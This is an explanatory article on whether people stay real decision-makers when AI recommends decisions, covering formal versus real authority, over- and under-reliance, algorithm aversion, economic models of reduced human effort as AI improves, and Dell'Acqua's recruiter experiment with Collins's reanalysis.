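# Do people remain active decision-makers when AI makes the decisions? Disengagement, algorithm aversion and the value of choice

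## What it means to remain the decision-maker

AI systems now recommend, and sometimes make, decisions that people used to make without them, such as whether a bank grants a loan, which applicants a firm interviews, what treatment a doctor considers and whether a judge grants bail. In many such settings, a person still makes the final decision. The hope is that this person will catch the system's errors. But people may stop checking and approve whatever the system proposes, or they may reject recommendations that are better than their own judgement, sometimes because they would rather choose for themselves. Economists, psychologists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have each studied parts of this problem.

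The most common phrase is "human in the loop". *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines that human as a decision-maker who keeps the discretion to override recommendations that an AI has generated first. Someone who never uses that discretion, or uses it badly, still meets the definition.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

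Suppose a bank's rules give a lending manager the final decision on every loan application. A program reads each file and proposes "grant" or "refuse". She has sixty files a day, sees a short summary of each, and signs whatever the program proposes. She has full formal authority, since she could reject the next proposal and nobody would object. But real authority lies with the program, because replacing it with a different program would change which loans the bank makes, while replacing her with a manager who has the same habits would not.

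A superior who approves a subordinate's proposals need not be lazy. In Aghion and Tirole's account, she can always reverse them, but she will refrain if he is much better informed and they want roughly the same thing, because if she overrules him while poorly informed, she is likely to pick something worse. In their model, the superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability *e*. If she is informed, she takes the option she prefers. Otherwise, she approves what he proposes. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the manager properly studies one file in five and the program reaches a firm proposal on nine in ten, the program controls 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the decisions.

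Overload and hurry both lower *E*. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the document is finished, when they usually have to accept it. People who review an AI's output often get involved just as late. The pattern long predates software. Shareholders have limited control over their directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send them.

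The manager is in the middle of such a chain, below the bank. Economists call the bank the principal, the party that sets the rules and bears the result. They would call the manager the agent, but "worker" avoids confusion with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to the 1997 model, in which the choice of who holds formal authority also affects how hard the worker tries.

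### From advice to full delegation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to carry out. Several working arrangements fall between no automation and complete automation. They differ in what is left for the person to do and in what happens if the person does nothing.

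| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the person still does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Nothing | Gathers information, weighs it, decides | There is no decision |
| AI advice | Offers a recommendation or an analysis | Forms a view, weighs the advice, decides | There is no decision |
| Human approval | Prepares a complete decision | Accepts or rejects it | The decision waits |
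| AI decision with override | Decides and acts | Watches, and steps in if something looks wrong | The AI's decision stands |
| Full delegation | Decides and acts, case after case | Chooses the system and its limits beforehand, looks at results afterwards | The AI's decision stands |

The important difference is between the third and fourth rows. An inattentive approver still has to sign, while an inattentive supervisor of a system that acts by default does nothing. Override can still work well when people know where the machine tends to fail. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers take over when they see snow. Delegation differs from both approval and override because the person hands over the decision before it is made and has no individual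 case in which to intervene.

Most laboratory evidence comes from the second row. Researchers took the set-up from the judge-advisor framework, developed in older work on human advice, in which an advisor gives a view and a judge decides what to do with it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020. In sequential studies the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise, while in concurrent studies the task and the advice arrive together. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used a version of the sequential form. Yet Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI is involved. Participants in the typical experiment have therefore already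 done some thinking of their own, which the lending manager never had to do.

Advice also varies in how much thinking it leaves to the person. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that only supplied analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate made people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice, whether the AI performed well or poorly.

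### The parts of a decision

A person can hand some parts of a decision to a machine and keep others, though a ladder of arrangements suggests that control passes all at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a standard reference in human factors, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. One hospital might let software collect every test result and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Another might have the doctor examine the patient and the software weigh the findings.

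For the question of who decides, it helps to keep four things apart:

- holding the right to decide;
- gathering the information;
- weighing it;
- answering for the result.

The lending manager has the right to decide and will have to answer for the loans if they go bad, but she doesn't gather or weigh the information. A junior analyst who prepares her files by hand would gather and weigh it without having the right to decide. Both could truthfully say they took part in the decision, but they would mean different things by it.

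A person can also weigh evidence that she didn't gather. Fok and Weld describe a design in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options but recommends none, so the person must stay active to reach a decision. The AI does much of the gathering, and the person may still have real authority over the decision, though the selection of evidence can steer her.

Unlike the other three parts of deciding, answering for the result is a relation to other people, such as a customer, an employer or a court, and no designer can automate it. It tends to stay with whoever signed, even after the other parts have moved elsewhere, which is why legal duties of oversight attach to people who may have little real authority.

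### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The same person can do both. Suppose the lending program predicts whether each of 100 borrowers will repay and gets 85 right. The manager, who used to sign blindly, now looks at every case. She corrects 5 of the program's 15 errors but also overrides 15 of its 85 right answers, which leaves 75 right.

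| | AI right (85 cases) | AI wrong (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager follows the AI (80 cases)** | Justified acceptance: 70, final decision right | Over-reliance: 10, final decision wrong |
| **Manager overrides the AI (20 cases)** | Under-reliance: 15, final decision wrong | Justified override: 5, final decision right |

Together they are right in 70 + 5 = 75 cases. The bank would have done better if she had kept signing everything unread, because the program alone would have been right in 85.

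The manager trusts the program too much in some cases and too little in others, on the same task. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate final accuracy as the AI's accuracy, plus the justified overrides, minus the unjustified ones. In a yes-or-no task, an override is therefore likely to help only where the AI is more likely wrong than right. Of the manager's 20 overrides, 5 corrected an error and 15 replaced a right answer, which lowered the score from 85 to 75. Had she picked 20 cases to override at random, she would on average have caught 3 errors and spoiled 17 right answers, for a score of 71. She can tell good advice from bad a little better than chance, but not well enough to improve on a program that is right 85 per cent of the time.

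Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is the worse failure depends on how they are measured. She accepted 10 of 15 wrong recommendations (67 per cent) and rejected 15 of 85 right ones (18 per cent), so over-reliance looks worse by rate. Compared with the AI working alone, however, all the loss in performance comes from under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this tension in published research. Teams that outperform the human alone but not the AI alone seem to under-rely on the AI, yet in the same experiments most of the lost performance was attributed to people accepting bad advice. The researchers therefore distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell which recommendations to follow.

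The same analysis can be roughly applied to the manager. Someone who also overrode the program 20 times, but chose the right cases, would have corrected all 15 errors and spoiled only 5 right answers, scoring 95. Of the 25 points the manager lost, then, 5 came from overriding too often and 20 from overriding the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the program more, or to trust it less, would address only the 5-point loss. These figures measure her against a perfect score, whereas Guo and colleagues compare people with what a rational decision-maker could achieve on the information available.

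Real teams show the same mixture. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people in quiz teams with access to two AI systems missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to take correct help (under-reliance), and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). But under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent when one of the AIs confirmed a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance passed 10 per cent when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The invented score of 75 is also plausible. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from an experiment with professional recruiters that those with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate were right about 74 per cent of the time.

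### An old comparison

People knew that a mechanical rule could beat an expert long before anyone called such a rule AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' informal judgement with formulas that combined the facts of a case in a fixed way. He counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock also quotes a later count of 136 studies, no more than 5 per cent of which found the clinician's informal judgement more accurate.

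Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate, by 13 per cent in the most stringent sample. The advantage varied with the kind of prediction and with how much information the practitioner and the formula each had. Preferring human judgement to a formula known to be at least as accurate is now called algorithm aversion. But the pooled studies compared the expert's predictions with the formula's, whereas the lending manager sees the formula's answer before she gives hers. The studies therefore don't show how accurate the two will be together.

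### Why agreement proves little

A reviewer's acceptance of 97 per cent of an AI's recommendations is weak evidence of disengagement, partly because competent judges usually agree anyway. If a person and an AI are each right 95 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in about 90 cases out of 100 without seeing each other's answers.

Guo and colleagues define reliance using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, people also count as over-reliant if they start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it, even though the advice changed nothing. The stricter definition requires a record of the person's first answer, which is missing in the common workplace arrangement where people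 see the AI's answer from the start.

The rate of agreement also doesn't determine how good the decisions are. The manager followed the program in 80 per cent of cases and the pair scored 75. With the same rate of agreement, they could have scored anything from 65, if all her overrides had replaced right answers, to 95. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) show an even wider range in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where a person who follows an AI of 66.7 per cent accuracy in 66.7 per cent of cases may end up with an accuracy anywhere between 33.3 and 100 per cent.

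Following the AI can also be a considered policy. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and defers, but the AI is wrong, the reliance is inappropriate under a definition based only on the outcome. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the AI could be *expected* to do better, just as a patient who chose the best doctor in the world was not foolish just because the treatment failed. By that test, near-total agreement may be the right strategy, though someone who always defers because of the AI's past performance cannot improve on its results. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the related objection that calling operators complacent because they failed to detect a signal blames them for the failure. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes this objection from the literature on safety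 investigations.

Better evidence of disengagement comes from what people do before they agree, including whether they open the file, how long they spend on it and whether they look for anything the AI left out. It also helps to compare how often they agree when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The manager followed 82 per cent of the right recommendations and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. If she had signed everything without reading it, both figures would have been 100 per cent.

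## Why a better AI can make people try less

Economists argue that a better AI gives even a conscientious manager less reason to read the files she signs, because the more cases it gets right without her, the fewer results her own effort can change. Athey and colleagues modelled this idea and found that an organisation can end up worse off by installing a better AI. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it is useful for showing which assumptions produce the loss.

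### The set-up

Suppose a borrower has fallen behind and the bank can respond in several ways. One is best for the bank and worth *B* to it. Another is best for the lending manager and gives her a private benefit *b*, perhaps because it pleases a client she will deal with for years. Others would hurt both of them. The bank can also do nothing, which is worth zero to both. At first nobody knows which response is which, and picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing.

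Two parameters, α and β, describe how far their interests agree. The bank gets *B* from its own favourite and α*B* from the manager's. The manager gets *b* from her own favourite and β*b* from the bank's. Both parameters are greater than 0 and at most 1, where 1 means full agreement.

The AI works out the options with probability *E*, its capability, and using it costs nothing. When it succeeds, it proposes the option the bank likes best. The manager works out the options with probability *e*, her effort, at a personal cost *g*(*e*) that rises at an increasing rate. The bank first gives the final decision to either the manager or the AI. The manager then chooses how hard to work, knowing *E* but not whether the AI will succeed in this case.

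In the 1997 model, *E* described a human superior, who needed time and effort to learn about a case. Aghion and Tirole argued that some overload was good for a firm, because an overloaded superior could credibly promise not to interfere, and her subordinates would show more initiative. An AI doesn't get too busy to interfere, so an organisation that wants the same effect has to produce it deliberately.

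### Effort under each arrangement

If the manager has the final decision and works out the options, she gets *b*. If she fails, she can still accept the AI's proposal, which arrives with probability *E* and gives her β*b*. Success is therefore worth *b* − *E*β*b* to her, and she adds effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings:

(1 − *E*β)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

Here *g*′(*e*) is the cost of the last bit of effort. If the AI has the final decision, her findings matter only when it has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*:

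(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

A higher *E* shrinks the left side of both equations, so she stops sooner. A better AI makes failure less painful if she decides, and makes her findings less likely to be needed if the AI decides. Since β is at most 1, *E*β is never larger than *E*, so she works at least as hard when she decides as when the AI does. Her effort is the same in both cases if β = 1, because she then likes the bank's favourite as much as her own.

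In this basic version, the AI either finds the bank's best option or finds nothing, so it never gives a confident wrong answer. The bank loses money when the AI finds nothing and the manager hasn't looked. People's disengagement can therefore lose the bank money without any over-reliance on the AI.

For a better AI to make the manager try less, it also has to do the same job she does. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and closer checks make people behave better. By that logic, an AI that audited her finished files might make her work harder.

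### The numbers

Let *b* = 1, α = 0.8 and the cost of effort be *e*²/2, so that *g*′(*e*) = *e*. The AI has the final decision. The manager's effort is then 1 − *E*, and the bank's payoff, as a share of *B*, is

*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)*e* = *E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)²

| AI capability *E* | Manager's effort *e* | Bank's payoff | Payoff if her effort had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
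| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bank does worst at *E* = 0.375. The AI then solves 37.5 per cent of cases, the manager solves another 39 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent go unsolved. The bank doesn't get back to its starting result until the AI solves 75 per cent of cases.

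With this cost of effort, the dip appears only if α*b* is above one half, meaning that the manager working alone would bring the bank more than half of what a perfect AI would. The example is extreme because it sets *b* = 1, so the unaided manager always finds the answer. If she found it only 60 per cent of the time by herself (*b* = 0.6), she would still try less as the AI improved, but every improvement would help the bank. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that a better AI always helps the organisation if the worker's interests are far enough from the organisation's, or if her effort responds weakly enough.

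Giving the manager the final decision makes her work harder, but it can lower the bank's payoff. At *E* = 0.375 and β = 0.8, her effort rises from 0.625 to 0.70, while the bank's payoff falls from 0.6875 to 0.6725 because she now picks her own favourite even when the AI has found the bank's. If β is only 0.4, meaning she dislikes the AI's choices more, her effort rises to 0.85 and the bank's payoff rises to 0.74. Once *E* reaches α, the bank should always give the AI the decision, because relying on the AI is then at least as good for the bank on average as getting the manager's favourite for certain.

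### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues classify AI systems by who has the final decision and by whether the organisation would gain from a better system.

| | Organisation wants a better AI | Organisation wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides** | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| **Worker decides** | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is close to perfect, and its developers aim to remove the human altogether. Augmentation AI is weaker and works alongside a worker whose goals closely match the organization's and whose effort hardly falls when the AI improves. Miller (2020), a Stanford business school article based on an interview with Athey, gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications but doesn't make the lending decision.

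An unreliable AI makes the final decision, but the organisation deliberately limits its ability so that the worker keeps looking. The worked example doesn't support this policy, because the bank's payoff falls and then rises as the AI improves, so the bank does best with either no AI or the best one it can get. A deliberately mediocre AI would make sense only if people kept up their effort alongside a modest AI and then gave up quickly as it improved. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar result from a different model, in which team members respond to whether the person before them worked. It finds that an employer may prefer an AI that occasionally shirks to one that always works.

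With antagonistic AI, the strangest of the four, the worker keeps the final decision, but the organisation chooses a system whose proposals she will dislike, so that she has a reason to find something better. Suppose that *b* = 0.9, α = 0.8 and *E* = 0.5. Without any AI, the manager's effort is 0.9 and the bank gets 0.72. With a helpful AI (β = 0.8), her effort drops to 0.54 and the bank gets 0.66. If the AI's proposals are instead worth 0.7 to the bank and nothing to her, she works as hard as she would without AI. The bank's payoff rises to 0.755 because it can also fall back on the AI's proposals when she fails.

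The hiring example in Miller's article shows a difficulty with this idea. Managers who prefer applicants like themselves might read every application more carefully if an unbiased AI kept recommending other people. But they would be working harder to hire the applicants they prefer, which doesn't help an owner who wants unbiased hiring. Letting the AI overrule them would remove the bias but leave the owner with unmotivated managers.

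### When a check is worth the trouble

Real AI systems sometimes give wrong answers. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who has to hire or reject a candidate and sees a signal from an AI. She uses the signal and what she knows about candidates in general to work out the probability that this candidate is good. She can act on that probability or make the effort to find out for certain. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, and making the effort subtracts *C*.

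A check therefore leaves her with 1 − *C*, so she checks only if the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the AI has left enough doubt. This means she can make better decisions when the AI's signal leaves her less certain. Suppose *C* = 0.1. If the signal leaves her 85 per cent certain, acting on it is worth 0.85 and checking is worth 0.90, so she checks and is always right. If it leaves her 95 per cent certain, acting on it is worth 0.95, so she follows it without checking and is wrong one time in twenty.

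Dell'Acqua's first theorem extends this to the AI as a whole by showing that a more precise AI can make joint decisions less accurate. If the AI is useless and the candidates' quality is uncertain, the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. She also makes none if the AI is perfect, even though she checks nothing. Between these extremes, some of the decisions she doesn't check are wrong, so joint accuracy first falls and then recovers as the AI improves.

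The fall may be small. If half the candidates are good and *C* = 0.1, his formulas give these results:

| AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | Together they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% of cases | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

From the second row to the third, accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points and the number of checks falls by about half. Joint accuracy cannot fall below 90 per cent here, because she skips a check only when the chance of error is under 10 per cent. The model can explain why a better AI might make decisions somewhat worse, but it cannot explain a collapse in accuracy when checks take this little effort.

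The second theorem is that algorithm aversion improves decisions. Dell'Acqua uses the term to mean believing that the AI is less accurate than it is, which is narrower than its usual sense. If the recruiter's AI justifies 95 per cent certainty but she thinks she can be only 85 per cent certain, she checks and gets the decision right, avoiding the one-in-twenty chance of error that comes with relying on the AI.

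But this works only because a check in the model always reveals the truth. If her own assessment were right 80 per cent of the time and she went by it, her distrust would lower accuracy from 95 per cent to 80. The lending manager whose overrides took the bank from 85 right decisions to 75 was in that position. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his simplification rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than an overconfident human. He expects the first theorem to hold without the simplification, though joint accuracy would then be lower with a useless AI than with a perfect one. The second theorem might not hold. He also tested the first prediction in the field, with 181 professional recruiters.

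### Sensible for the worker, costly for someone else

The recruiter who skips the check at 95 per cent certainty has made no mistake by her own standards, because the effort of checking, which she counts as 0.10, outweighs the 0.05 chance of error it would remove. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) applies the same reasoning to accepting advice. A rational person follows the AI unless her own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than her effort divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. She may therefore follow an AI she knows is less accurate than she is. If the time she saves goes into other useful work, an employer who measures only accuracy will wrongly count her choice as a failure.

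Whether trying less is a failure depends on who bears the consequences of the errors. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to verify, weighing success against the cost to herself, while the institution judges her by results. The worker and the institution can be in conflict even if they agree completely about which decision is best. In the model of Athey and colleagues, with α = β = *b* = 1 and the same cost of effort as before, an AI with *E* = 0.5 lowers the bank's payoff from 1 to 0.75 but raises the manager's, after subtracting the cost of her effort, from 0.50 to 0.625. She gains because the AI provides part of the benefit without the effort of looking, which falls entirely on her.

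The firm and the recruiter can differ in how much they lose from an error, just as they can differ in how much the effort of checking matters to them. Suppose Dell'Acqua's firm loses ten times as much from an error as the recruiter does. The firm would want a check whenever the chance of error was above 1 per cent, but she would check only when it was above 10 per cent. Whenever the AI left her between 90 and 99 per cent certain, she would skip a check the firm wanted. A self-employed lender who bore all her losses would have no such conflict. If she judged the AI correctly, a better one could not leave her worse off, because she could always ignore it.

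### When the AI is almost always right

As *E* approaches 1, the manager's effort falls toward zero, but the bank also needs it less. In the worked example, when the AI solves nine cases in ten, she makes a tenth of her original effort and the bank still gets 0.91. This result assumes that the cases the AI cannot solve are no more important than the rest. If the AI handles ordinary loans well but fails on the largest ones, she will make little effort on the loans where the bank needs it most.

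The bank could try to restore the worker's effort by paying her a bonus for accuracy. Athey and colleagues leave pay out and consider only who gets the decision. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, build on earlier work by Bastani and Cachon to show why such a bonus becomes expensive as the AI improves. The worker's effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. Most right answers would have been right without it, so a bonus for each one mainly rewards her for the AI's accuracy.

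To see how fast the cost grows, suppose that effort *e* catches a share *e* of the AI's errors and costs the worker *e*²/2. A worker who gets a bonus *R* for each right answer, alongside an AI that is wrong with probability *p*, chooses *e* = *Rp*. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a bonus of 5 gets her to catch half of its errors. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus has to be 50, although the effort still costs her only 0.125 and now raises accuracy by just half a percentage point. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the answers avoids this problem, whether it uses random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy or agreement with colleagues. Under these more elaborate rules, the minimum payment rises more slowly as the AI improves, but it still has no upper limit. They propose planting known errors among the AI's answers and paying people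 to correct them.

When an employer cannot afford the bonus needed to get people to check the AI's work, the check may no longer be worth having. If all errors do about the same harm, catching half of them is worth a tenth as much once the AI makes a tenth as many, and the employer may as well stop paying for the check. The paradox matters when the few remaining errors are very harmful, because the employer still needs people's effort and cannot get it by rewarding accuracy alone.

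### Skill, and help that sometimes fails

The models so far treat each decision separately and take the worker's ability as given. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) starts with a simpler case in which better AI never lowers output. Skill, effort and AI assistance all contribute to a task, and the worker adds effort until more isn't worth it. As the AI improves, she works less and output stays the same. Once the AI does so much that she stops working altogether, further improvements raise output.

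This differs from the bank's experience because she knows exactly how much help she will get, while the lending manager had to choose her effort before knowing whether the AI would find anything. If the manager could start work only after the AI had failed, she would keep her effort at 1 in those cases, and the bank would get the payoffs in the last column of the first table, which never fall.

Aouad and colleagues then consider an unreliable AI, which helps with a fixed probability and otherwise contributes nothing. The worker must choose how much effort to put in before she knows whether it will work. In a simple version of their model, a finished job is worth 1, the effort of doing it all by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 0.3, and the AI works 80 per cent of the time. With no AI, she does the whole job and output is 1. If the AI can do half the job when it works, she does the other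 half, and average output falls to 0.9. If it can do the whole job but is no more reliable, she does nothing and average output falls to 0.8. Her own payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and then to 0.80, so she has reason to welcome the more capable AI even though output falls.

Their general result is that output can fall as the AI becomes more capable if the value of extra work declines at an accelerating rate, but always rises if that decline slows. The loss disappears if workers can see the AI's output and judge it perfectly before deciding how much work to do.

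In the model, people gain skill through effort and lose it over time, so when a better AI makes them try less, their skill also gradually falls. Suppose the AI raises the output of skilled workers from 100 to 105 and of unskilled workers from 60 to 62, but the skilled share of the workforce falls from 70 to 50 per cent. Average output then drops from 88 to 83.5, even though both groups produce more. A short trial comparing people of equal skill would miss this drop because it would measure only the gains within each group.

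Aouad and colleagues find that output can fall in this way when learning is more sensitive to the AI than production is, and when skills fade quickly. Foundational skills that people hardly forget are therefore at less risk than recent or advanced ones. As an example, they cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive, and scored 17 per cent lower on a later test of understanding. In their model, output can still fall when workers foresee the loss of skill and plan for it, so short-sightedness is not the only possible cause.

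Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce everyone's effort equally. In a further version of the model, skilled workers are better at telling when the AI has failed. A beginner who can't tell may decide that extra work isn't worthwhile on average and do none, while an expert with the same AI does extra work only where it has failed. Only the expert keeps practising, so over time the workforce can split into a highly skilled group and a low-skilled one, with few people in between.

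## Two screening experiments with professionals

Dell'Acqua's model predicts that people with a more accurate AI will check less and may decide worse. He tested this on recruiters, who screen applicants for a living. In a later experiment, evaluators decided which health innovations should advance in a competition. This experiment tested whether written reasons for an AI's recommendation make people check more or less, a question the models leave out. In both experiments, the person made the final decision.

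### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform, all with at least a year's experience, and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. He paid them for an hour at their usual rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to decide whether each applicant was good enough to interview, based only on mathematical ability. They could pick as many applicants as they liked.

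He built the applications from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which includes a mathematics test, so he knew how each applicant had scored and could mark every decision right or wrong. Recruiters saw the applicant's name and had to click buttons to see other details, such as education. The platform recorded their clicks and time spent as measures of effort.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no AI. The 85 per cent system was the best that some 400 software engineers had built from the same data in an earlier experiment, and the 75 per cent system combined two middling entries. The instructions gave the accuracy of each recruiter's AI. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning the right answer each time. They then judged 32 without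 feedback, and these decisions determined their bonus. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 scored decisions.

Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision. He combined the decision and the rating into a score from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (right and extremely confident). For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus his estimate of that AI's effect.

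| Group | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Score with confidence | Seconds per application | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Weaker AI (75%) | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Better AI (85%) | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The study became well known for finding that recruiters with the weaker AI did better than those with the better one. When choosing whom to interview, they did better by one percentage point, with a p-value of 0.52. This means a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time if the two systems had the same effect. The data are compatible with anything from a lead of about four points for the weaker AI to a lead of about two for the better one. The difference approaches significance only on the score that includes confidence, where the p-value is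 0.06, or 0.05 once Dell'Acqua also controls for experience and initial accuracy.

The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they hardly opened more of the file, since the differences in clicks were small and not statistically significant. They may have thought longer about the same information, or hesitated longer when they disagreed with the AI.

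The comparison with recruiters who had no AI fits the theory less well. In Dell'Acqua's model, people check most when the AI is useless and less as it improves, so a 75 per cent AI should have reduced effort somewhat. Instead, it raised the time spent by half, while the better AI left it about the same as with no AI. "Falling asleep" suggests that the better AI made people less attentive than they would have been without it, and the timings don't show that. Nobody spent long anyway, since at 20 seconds each the 32 scored applications took less than eleven minutes.

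Dell'Acqua also estimates how following the AI affected accuracy, using only the recruiters given one of the two imperfect systems. Following the AI more often lowered the score that includes confidence, though this estimate is only marginally significant, and had no clear effect on the accuracy of the decisions themselves. The calculation assumes that the AI's quality affected accuracy only through how often recruiters followed it. This is hard to accept because the better AI also gave better recommendations and the weaker one made recruiters take longer.

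According to his abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. His own comparison over time gives little support for this. The weaker AI's advantage over no AI was 3.3 points in the first 16 scored rounds and 3.1 in the last 16.

### Experience

Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage to experienced recruiters. He counted people as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience in recruiting, as 72 per cent did. Adding his estimates to the averages without AI gives these shares of right decisions:

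| Group | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Weaker AI | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Better AI | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Perfect AI | 86.7% | 84.1% |

Only experienced recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the better one. Dell'Acqua writes that they did worse than inexperienced recruiters with both the better and the perfect AI. With the better AI, however, they only improved less over working without AI, and still made more correct decisions than inexperienced recruiters. With the perfect AI, they made fewer. His explanation is that experienced people are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI makes mistakes they can catch and hurts when it makes none.

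Only 49 of the 162 recruiters counted as less experienced, or about a dozen for each version of the AI. Recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before showed a similar pattern. With the weaker AI, they spent 16 seconds longer on each application than comparable recruiters without AI.

### Were the recruiters asleep enough?

In December 2024, Collins, an economist who writes about decision-making, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same table of results. The better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time on its own, but the recruiters who had it overrode it often enough to bring that down to 74 per cent. Recruiters with the weaker AI matched its 75 per cent accuracy, because their good and bad changes roughly cancelled out. He argues that the recruiters, if anything, relied on the AI too little, and that it would be sensible to take people out of simple prediction tasks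 like this one.

His figures are correct. He had to assume that the published effects could be added to the 72.3 per cent average, and the results for recruiters with a perfect AI provide a check on this. These recruiters were right exactly when they followed the AI, so their accuracy should equal the rate at which they followed it. Dell'Acqua reports that they followed it 84.9 per cent of the time, and the addition gives an accuracy of 84.8 per cent.

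The results with the perfect AI are also the best evidence for Collins's view. The instructions told recruiters that the AI had been right in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the practice rounds gave them no reason to doubt this. They still overrode it about 15 per cent of the time, and were wrong every time.

The same figures show that recruiters with high-quality AI were about two points more accurate than those without AI, though this difference could be chance. This contradicts a popular account of the study, which Collins quotes. In his book *Co-Intelligence*, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

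Collins also suspects that the recruiters were influenced by some of the words used to describe their AI, and not by the difference between 85 and 75 per cent. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the "vast majority" of its recommendations were correct. For the weaker AI, the words were "well", "some" and "large majority". If he is right, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. He would like the experiment repeated with the words and numbers mixed. He expects that the difference in accuracy would disappear, because the treatment was weak and the p-value only just reached 0.05, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

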